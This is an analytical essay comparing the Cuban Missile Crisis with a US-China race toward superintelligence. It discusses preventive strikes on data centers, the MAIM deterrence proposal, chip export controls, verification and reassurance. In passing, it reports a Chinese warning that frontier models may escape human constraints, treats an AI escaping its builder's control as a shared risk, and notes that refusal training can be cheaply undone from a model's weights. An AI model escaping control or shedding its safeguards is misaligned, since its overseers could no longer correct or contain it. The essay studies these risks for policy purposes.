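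Morgan thinks that Soviet forces would likely have used these nuclear weapons, despite Moscow's order not to do so without permission, and that the United States would likely have responded with nuclear weapons. He is less sure that the exchange would have spread beyond Cuba.

But the chain starts with an American attack, and Morgan is probably too confident that Kennedy would have ordered one within two days. The fallback plan for a public trade suggests that Kennedy would have made at least one more offer. The danger would have grown with each refusal, because the Chiefs and several advisers were already pressing for a strike.

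The submarine incident now seems somewhat less close to nuclear use than it once seemed. In the version that Morgan accepts, B-59 had already surfaced when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, faced searchlights and warning shots from an American aircraft. He ordered a dive and shouted that he would fire the nuclear torpedo. Even in this milder account, a delay of a few seconds may have mattered a great deal. An officer carrying signaling equipment blocked the ladder, which gave Arkhipov time to persuade Savitsky that the Americans were signaling, not attacking.

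Voorhees is probably right that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev would have chosen nuclear war. But the risk was still not small, because most of the plausible ways such a war could have started depended on decisions by other people. The two leaders' restraint kept the crisis from reaching the point where those people would have had to decide, but on 27 October it was unclear how much longer that restraint would be enough.

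### The hotline, the test ban and Soviet parity

The slow exchange of messages was the easiest problem to fix. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and the "hotline" opened on 30 August. It was a teletype rather than a telephone, so that each side could read and translate exact words instead of reacting to a voice.

Ten days before that agreement, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington calling for a fresh look at the Cold War. He said nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an opponent into "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war." Preble and Ruiz cite the speech as evidence of what he had learned from the crisis.

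On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had failed to agree on a complete ban, largely because the Americans wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than Khrushchev would allow. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. It worked because each side could check the other from a distance, as with the counting of missiles at sea. It reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on developing weapons through underground tests.

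The Soviet Union also kept building missiles. While negotiating the removal of the weapons from Cuba, Kuznetsov told McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The crisis can explain only part of the build-up that people often date from this remark, since Khrushchev had already reorganized the ICBM program and wanted a much larger force. His colleagues removed him in October 1964, before he could benefit from the build-up, and the Cuban gamble was among their complaints.

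The American ICBM force leveled off at 1,054 launchers in 1967. The Soviet Union, which had 42 ICBMs during the crisis, overtook it around 1970. The United States still had more warheads, but neither side could still hope to escape devastating retaliation. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on each side and left the Soviet Union with more.

The United States risked war to stop the Soviet Union from placing 40 launchers in Cuba, but within a decade it accepted many hundreds more on Soviet soil. This later shift in the nuclear balance was far larger but came gradually.

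## How a rival nearing decisive AI might be perceived and handled, 2025 to 2026

Writers who compare the Cuban crisis with the race to develop artificial intelligence think AI could shift power as suddenly as Khrushchev tried to, and by much more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Some analysts think the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to dominate all its rivals. A government that saw a rival approaching that point would have to decide, as Kennedy did, whether to accept the change, bargain over it or use force to stop it.

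### Published comparisons with 1962

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, ask whether fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage through AI could lead to a preventive war between the United States and China. They think either country might risk nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba, rather than accept that prospect. They think the danger would be greatest if the rival's best AI systems were visibly going through an "intelligence explosion," in which each generation of AI helps build a better one faster than the last.

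Rendall and his coauthors also give reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI program. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Rendall and his coauthors find it hard to imagine either government going to war over activity that looks harmless. On this point they cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work.

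Analysts also disagree about whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. Some fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defense. James Fearon, who developed the theory of commitment problems, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner can exploit it. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to shoot in a crisis.

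The comparison with 1962 is slightly inaccurate. Kennedy did not think the missiles in Cuba would give Khrushchev a decisive advantage. He acted largely because he had publicly warned against them and feared what would follow if they stayed. The crisis therefore cannot show how a government behaves when it believes a rival is about to become dominant. It may still support the argument indirectly, since if one president ran a serious risk of war to undo a modest shift in power, a later one might run at least as large a risk to prevent a decisive one.

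The power-shift arithmetic that makes an attack on Cuba look unattractive can be adapted to AI. Suppose again that everything in dispute is worth 100 and that the two sides would lose 2,000 between them in a nuclear war. Suppose also that a rival with superintelligence would take the entire 100. A strike that was certain to prevent this would be worth ordering only if the chance of it leading to nuclear war was below 5 percent (100 divided by 2,000).

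A real attacker could not be certain that the rival's program would lead to dominance, or that bombing would stop it. If the attacker saw a 20 percent chance of dominance and a 50 percent chance that bombing would work, the strike would save only 10 on average. The highest acceptable chance of nuclear war would then fall to 0.5 percent, the same as for the missiles in Cuba.

The result of this calculation with invented figures changes greatly if leaders think domination by a rival would be almost as bad as nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A leader willing to take that risk might also risk war for the same reason.

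In a Hoover Institution working paper dated 2 June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson draws parallels with the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for détente through AI arms control. That period includes the Cuban Missile Crisis and the earlier missile gap, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. The factors Ferguson lists in the AI competition include the number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), the supply of electricity, and elite engineers, who he says number in the hundreds.

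Inspectors could count some of these things, much as American pilots counted missiles on the decks of Soviet ships. But a government would learn much less about its rival's power from a count of chip factories than Kennedy learned from a count of R-12s. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about which was ahead.

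Kenneth Payne uses the missile crisis to discuss AI as an adviser. He thinks a system programmed to assume that opponents are rational might have made mistakes in 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. The CIA's human analysts had made one such mistake in their estimate that September.

### How the two governments describe the stakes

Donald Trump summed up the American view when he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote the statement, citing a New York Times article of 14 September 2026. Trump also said that the United States was leading "China, and all others." His administration had titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and said it would pursue "global AI dominance."

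The idea that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage was influential in Washington before Trump returned to office. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, policymakers came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for a long time. If all three were true, the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from building it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

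In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, one of the most authoritative Chinese statements on AI. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. If that is right, a country could win the race and still be endangered by its own AI, a possibility that Trump's slogan leaves out.

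There is also some evidence that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, examined the question in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded that a messy mixture of all four fits best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

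Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and his coauthors compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's estimates during the missile gap are an example.

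Most of this evidence concerns what Chinese officials say and do in public. Scholars at China's National Defense University have written about how AGI would change warfare, so the armed forces are at least considering the subject. Soviet officials had misled Americans with their public statements, first exaggerating their ICBM force and then concealing the missiles in Cuba. American analysts should therefore give more weight to what China builds and buys than to what its officials say, but without repeating the CIA's mistake of assuming that factories were producing as much as they could.

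China could also find itself in Kennedy's position, having to choose between accepting a rival's advance and trying to stop it. The research group Epoch AI puts the United States ahead by several months, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), so if either country approached decisive AI soon, it would more likely be the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in June 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, seemed to assume that it could get there without China starting a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues regard that assumption as a weak point in his plan. They also fear that American talk of a race could push China into one even if it is not racing now.

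### Responses and their counterparts

Most of the proposals for dealing with a rival close to decisive AI resemble something that Kennedy did or considered.

| In 1962 and 1963 | For a rival nearing decisive AI | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| The public warnings of September 1962 | A known readiness to sabotage any bid for sole AI dominance | Deter the rival before it commits itself |
| An air strike on the missile sites | Cyberattacks, infiltration or bombing of data centers | Destroy or delay what the rival already has |
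| The quarantine | Controls on exports of advanced chips | Slow further growth |
| Dispersing the bombers | Stronger defenses and more resilient AI systems | Make the rival's gain less dangerous |
| The hotline | Talks between the two governments about AI | Reduce misunderstanding and shared risks |

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that made an aggressive bid for sole AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. If the state's leaders knew this, they would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and his coauthors consider sabotage relatively easy and think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They recommend combining deterrence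 with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces with AI.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, the threatened state would act first, against a project that had not yet harmed it. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack, closer to the air strike Kennedy considered than to the retaliation he threatened on 22 October if anyone launched a missile from Cuba.

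MAIM would be most useful if nobody ever had to carry out its threat of sabotage. If a rival went ahead anyway, the government that had made the threat would, like Kennedy on 16 October, find that something it had publicly ruled out was happening. It would have to attack, back down or find a response in between. It could also fail to notice the project or grasp its importance, and so miss the chance to act. A government that expected to win the race might prefer to keep going rather than start a round of sabotage in which its own data centers were targets.

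Data centers have become military targets. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings and cutting power to equipment. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March.

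These attacks show that a fairly cheap weapon can damage a data center. They provide little evidence about how China or the United States would react to a strike on its own territory, because the countries involved were already at war and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### The CNAS report and the replies to it

Stokes considered what the United States should do if China seemed likely to build AGI first, and several news outlets reported that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centers. None of his nine recommendations in the executive summary of CNAS's report mentions bombing. The closest is for the government to hold "a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommended opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and allies, developing better ways to track progress toward AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China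 got it first.

In the body of the report, according to The Star, he wrote that in an extreme case the government should consider strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system was finished. Officials would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

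Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He was less worried about cyberattacks on AGI, which he said "might not provoke large-scale retaliation," as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

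The Star's headline, that someone had urged Washington "to consider military strikes," is therefore fair. Wilkins is less fair in describing the idea as simply bombing the competition "to smithereens," and is wrong that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes declined to judge whether AGI will emerge, and imagined a world in which it exists or soon will to work out the consequences.

One of those consequences weakens the case for attacking. In Stokes's view, the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other. It would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost compared with other methods, which might sometimes be impossible. Attacking a nuclear power to prevent an advantage it might not be able to use would be a very bad risk.

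William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the newspaper that striking data centers because of how China might later use them "would be the height of recklessness." A commentator in 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) wrote that technological competition is no reason to declare war, but acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision.

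Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, went further on 5 September. He argued that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States, according to yam News' *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* describes this as a threat of missile strikes on the American mainland. Hu also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear forces. He said he was not hoping for war, and that only the prospect of very severe consequences would deter an attack.

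Hu holds no government office, so this is not Chinese policy. But his reasoning is similar to what Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October 1962, that the Soviets could not let him destroy their missiles and kill their soldiers without responding. An American president planning to bomb a site in mainland China would have even more reason to expect a response, because the missile sites in Cuba were not on Soviet soil.

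### Chip controls as a quarantine

The United States restricts the sale to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI. These export controls are the closest existing counterpart to the quarantine. They limit how many chips China can add, but leave it with the chips it already has, the models it has trained and the people who trained them. In 1962 the quarantine similarly kept the R-14s out of Cuba but had no effect on the R-12s already there. A president can also tighten or relax either measure without killing anyone.

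Kennedy's quarantine blocked the only way Khrushchev had to get R-14s to Cuba, and Kennedy combined it with a demand to remove the missiles and with forces that could attack within days. Export controls mostly slow China down. They come with no comparable demand that Beijing could meet to have them lifted, and a determined government can use the time to develop its own chips.

A blockade also depends on what the blockading power lets through. Kennedy stopped missiles but allowed oil. American officials have repeatedly loosened the chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that even Washington does not consistently act as if it were in a race, since a government that believed the first country to build AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its main rival such chips.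 Stokes wants to keep American resources and technology from helping China's AI development.

Taiwan could play a role similar to Berlin's. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A president who put heavy pressure on China's AI program would have to consider whether Beijing might respond by blockading the island, which would also cut off much of America's chip supply.

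### Preparing before a crisis

Kennedy's advisers had to invent most of their policy in a week because they had not decided in September how to enforce his public warnings. The scenario exercise Stokes recommends could help avoid the same mistake with AI.

RAND is already running crisis exercises called "Day After AGI." Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security officials, and recommend how the government should respond to a development in frontier AI. Each scenario involves an acute crisis for national or economic security. An exercise can show officials what information they would need but don't have, though it cannot predict what a real president would do.

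Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose a strategy to make such a crisis less dangerous whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* recommends that the United States make its AI systems and AI industry more resilient, develop defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible. The Air Force did something similar when it scattered its bombers on 22 October.

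A government that could survive its rival's gain would have less reason to attack to prevent it. In the decade after the crisis, the United States tolerated hundreds of new Soviet ICBMs partly because it had submarines those missiles could not destroy. It is much less certain that any defense could provide similar security against superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller's approach is more convincing for a rival modestly ahead than for one with a decisive advantage.

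### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments began to build something like a hotline in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, discussed AI at their May meeting in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. A paper on the website of CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, urges making AI safety an important topic at high-level meetings because no country can manage some of the most serious risks alone.

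In early September the governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety in the middle of the month, yam News reported, citing Reuters. The agenda was to include cyberattacks carried out with AI. At that point Trump and Xi were planning to meet again on 24 September, this time in Washington. Stokes did not expect a breakthrough and said the best outcome would be for both sides to find the talks "constructive."

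The 1963 hotline had a much narrower purpose, to carry messages quickly once a crisis had begun. The two governments arranged the AI talks before any comparable crisis, and officials can use them to discuss what each side would regard as threatening. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were in contact throughout October 1962, and the crisis ended because each was willing to give something up.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that rivals cooperate in ways that do not require trust. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The cruise missile warheads near Guantánamo in October 1962 had no such devices. Sharing this information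 made American cities safer without making Soviet missiles more powerful. Research on controlling AI may be harder to separate from research on making it more capable.

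## Where the comparison with AI fails

Kennedy and Khrushchev could settle the crisis partly because missiles are large objects. A camera could record them, the government that owned them could order them home, and American pilots could count them on the decks of ships. AI has almost none of these properties. Some of the differences make a similar confrontation less likely, while others would make it harder to end.

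### Seeing what the rival has

After photo interpreters identified the missiles near San Cristóbal on 15 October 1962, there was little dispute among Kennedy's advisers that the missiles were there, and they argued instead about what to do. A government trying to judge how close a company is to building superintelligence could not find out from a photograph.

This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a government that threatens to sabotage a rival's project has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centers. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much and are much harder to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and hardware than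 its American counterparts. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

An observer can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or its spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond. American analysts made both errors about Soviet missiles within a few years. They first overestimated the ICBM force and then concluded that Khrushchev would not send missiles to Cuba.

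Even a friendly observer with unusual access has trouble measuring how fast a developer's AI is improving. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

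Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign government would have to steal the evidence and would then face the same uncertainty.

Computing power is easier to estimate than research progress, but estimates of it can also mislead. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing behind its Claude models had typically been too high. An analyst who believed them would have overestimated how much hardware a leading model requires, and might have dismissed a rival that had less. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that companies now train models to reason in a separate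 stage, in which each calculation can improve the model much more than in earlier training. A single total for all the calculations can therefore make a model look weaker than it is.

Analysts who use AI in their own work can also create false alarms. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war," which may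 be an exaggeration, since officials caught the mistake in time.

A government could make the same kind of mistake about a rival's AI program, although the incident did not involve measuring AI progress. Officials can also be wrong without relying on a chatbot, as McNamara was on 24 October 1962, when he expected a clash with Soviet ships that had turned around the day before.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a government does not need certainty to act. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), expects China to follow American AI closely, because it has capable spies and American companies probably cannot keep them out. He also thinks an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years, long enough for China to notice. The Americans in 1962 also lacked important facts, including where the warheads were. This reply is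 convincing about whether a government would know that its rival was making rapid progress, but less so about whether it could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one in time to act.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would help. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, so a quick, open race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Anthropic's reason for its redactions suggests a quick race would not be very open.

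### Knowing when it becomes dangerous

McNamara wanted any air strike to come before the missiles were operational. That threshold was somewhat unclear, since analysts kept revising their count of ready launchers, but it depended on things they could look for, such as launchers and warheads.

AI has no comparable line. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. He sees "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack." Delaney points out that a country could exploit this by enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

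Even a company with its own rules may not be able to settle when its AI has crossed a line. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Rival governments would have less data and more reason for suspicion, and would find it much harder to agree on when a line had been crossed.

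Delaney replies that a vague line can still deter, since Russia is more careful around NATO airspace because it does not know exactly what would get an aircraft shot down. Delaney adds that a worried government could show where its line was by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage. Kennedy also partly chose his line, since he accepted Soviet fighters and antiaircraft missiles in Cuba but not ground-to-ground missiles. Governments could choose a line for AI too, such as AI that improves itself without human researchers.

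The other side would still have to see when a project crossed that line. Minor sabotage may also be a poor signal, because a company whose training run fails may not realize that anyone attacked it.

### Undoing the change

Khrushchev reversed the shift in the nuclear balance by removing the missiles from Cuba, and bringing them back would have taken months. An AI model is much harder to remove. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that people can copy. Inspectors who watched a model being deleted might still not know whether a copy existed elsewhere, and the researchers who built it would still know how to build another.

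According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a worried country would have to verify that its rival's known AI systems could not or would not help to attack it, and that the rival had no secret ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the rival's territory. Weapons that scientists had designed with AI would also remain after the AI was gone.

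Brundage suggests accounting for the chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country had and ask how it was using it. Suppose a country had one million chips and could show what 950,000 of them were doing. A training run that would take all the chips five days would take the other 50,000 about a hundred days. Inspectors would have to decide whether to accept that delay, and better algorithms would keep shortening it. Brundage acknowledges that a country can also run data centers abroad, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether chips are doing civilian or military work.

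Supporters of the comparison can point out that Khrushchev did not give up any knowledge in 1962 either. The Soviet Union kept its missile designs and factories, and had hundreds more ICBMs within a decade. A settlement over AI might likewise aim only to end the immediate danger, by halting a training run or shutting down particular data centers. That could be enough to stop a crisis, but inspectors would have to stay, because restarting a data center would be quicker and easier to hide than shipping missiles back to Cuba.

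### Turning AI into power

Officials in 1962 knew roughly how far an R-12 missile could fly and what its warhead could destroy, yet they disagreed about how much 24 launchers mattered. The effect of superintelligence on the balance of power is far less certain. As Stokes argued in the CNAS report, a country would still have to turn the technology into power over others.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon explains some of the obstacles. AGI might produce a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, but people would still have to build the factories and reorganize the armed forces to use the drones. A strike to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would be even harder, because thousands of things would have to work the first time and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If AI made missile defenses nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle nuclear weapons into the country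 instead. A leader who accepted this reasoning would see much less to gain from bombing data centers.

But leaders may believe otherwise, and they act on what they believe. Mazarr, who expects gradual progress, concedes that "perceptions will be at least as important as reality." Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks this way yet, and Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

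### Who owns it and who is moving

The Soviet government owned the missiles in Cuba, so Khrushchev could order his officers to dismantle them. Private companies build the leading American AI systems, so a president who wanted to use those systems as a bargaining chip would first have to get control of them.

Patell and Guest think this difference matters less than it seems. They note that the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. China might therefore hold Washington responsible for a company's progress even if Washington had little say in it. This is a good argument about how a crisis could start, but it does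 not show how a president could carry out a settlement.

Khrushchev also made one sudden move in 1962, and Kennedy could demand that he undo it. The United States and China both keep advancing in AI, so there is no earlier situation to restore, and if the United States demanded that China stop, China could answer that the United States should stop too.

The Jupiter missiles had made the situation in 1962 less one-sided than Kennedy claimed, and they gave him something to trade. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Leaders might find a shared limit that they could verify easier to defend at home than a retreat.

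### Retaliation and loss of control

Kennedy had a large lead in nuclear weapons and overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba. An American president planning to attack data centers in China would have no such local advantage, and China could destroy American cities in return. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

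Defenders of the comparison can answer that Kennedy risked war even though he thought the Soviets already had enough weapons to "blow us up" without missiles in Cuba.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Khrushchev could back down because his country's survival did not depend on Cuba. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might keep accepting more risk.

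AI could also harm the country that builds it. Delaney points out that an American superintelligence that escaped human control could be as bad for China as one that Washington controlled. China might therefore want to stop the project even if it trusted American intentions. But the risk of losing control would also give the United States a reason to slow down, and Delaney suggests it could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries instead of a surrender.

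Khrushchev faced a milder version of this in 1962, and fear of losing control probably helped persuade him to settle. The same fear might persuade governments building AI to settle, but only if they recognized the danger while they could still stop.

### Less likely to start, harder to end

| Difference from 1962 | Effect on the chance of a crisis | Effect on ending one |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is hard to see | Hides some dangers but creates false alarms | Harder to prove that a project has stopped |
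| AI has no agreed point of danger | Less likely, because no single step seems worth a war | Harder to agree on what must stop |
| People can copy models and keep their knowledge | Little effect | Much harder to reverse the change |
| The effect on power is uncertain | Less likely, unless leaders expect the worst | Easier, if both sides accept that they may be wrong |
| Companies build AI | Little effect | Harder for leaders to carry out a bargain |
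| Both countries are advancing | More likely, because each keeps alarming the other | No earlier situation to restore, but both have something to trade |
| Both can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Less likely | Harder if either thinks its survival is at stake |
| AI could escape its builder's control | Adds a reason to attack and a reason to slow down | Easier, because both sides share the danger |

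On balance, the differences probably make a crisis less likely. A president would have to risk nuclear war on disputed evidence, over a danger with no clear starting point. Delaney takes MAIM seriously but estimates only about a 25 percent chance that threats or acts of sabotage will delay AI development by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying a 70 percent chance that China will fear losing its power, a 60 percent chance that it will then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

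Poor information can also make leaders act too soon. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other is about to sabotage its AI program and decides to strike first. McNamara's rule put pressure on Kennedy to attack before the missiles were ready, but he had an estimate of when they would be ready. A government that did not expect to recognize the last safe moment to attack might act long before it.

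If a crisis over AI did begin, its leaders would lack some of the most useful advantages Kennedy and Khrushchev had. Kennedy could name the specific weapons he wanted removed and watch them leave, but a promise to stop developing AI would be much harder to define, check or enforce.

### Whether a leader can reassure its rivals

The leading country could try to prevent a crisis by convincing its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy or subjugate them. Patell and Guest call this restraint and examine how the United States might demonstrate it. They give two reasons rivals might not believe an American promise. Superintelligence could make the United States so powerful that it would suffer little for breaking its word. American intentions could also change, because new people took office or because power changed the people already there.

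The first is a more severe form of the commitment problem that hung over Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba.

Making large sacrifices to show goodwill does not solve the problem. Suppose a government expects to gain 100 by dominating its rival later. Giving up 30 now proves little, because an aggressive government would also give up 30 to be left alone until it could take 100. A deposit of 30 that it would lose by attacking is better, since it reduces the gain from attacking to 70, but the government would still come out ahead. To remove the gain, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100, and nobody knows how large the gain from superintelligence might be.

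Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. An American government with superintelligence might seize the chips, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. They also consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Washington is far from accepting either idea today. More modest steps include giving Congress more say over first strikes and instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. None would be enough alone, but several together might reassure a rival somewhat.

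Partial reassurance could still be useful, because a rival would be unsure whether dominance was possible, whether the United States would achieve it, and whether the United States would abuse it. In the earlier invented example, a government that saw a 20 percent chance of being dominated by a rival would attack only if the risk of nuclear war was below 0.5 percent. If American restraint cut that estimate to 10 percent, the government would attack only if the risk was below 0.25 percent.

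Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programs, and to make those programs harder to destroy in case either side breaks the promise. He argues that MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards because it keeps each side constantly ready to strike first. Among other measures, he proposes protecting AI programs by dispersing and concealing parts of them. This would make an attack less tempting, but a rival would also find it harder to check that the United States was keeping any promise about what it was building.
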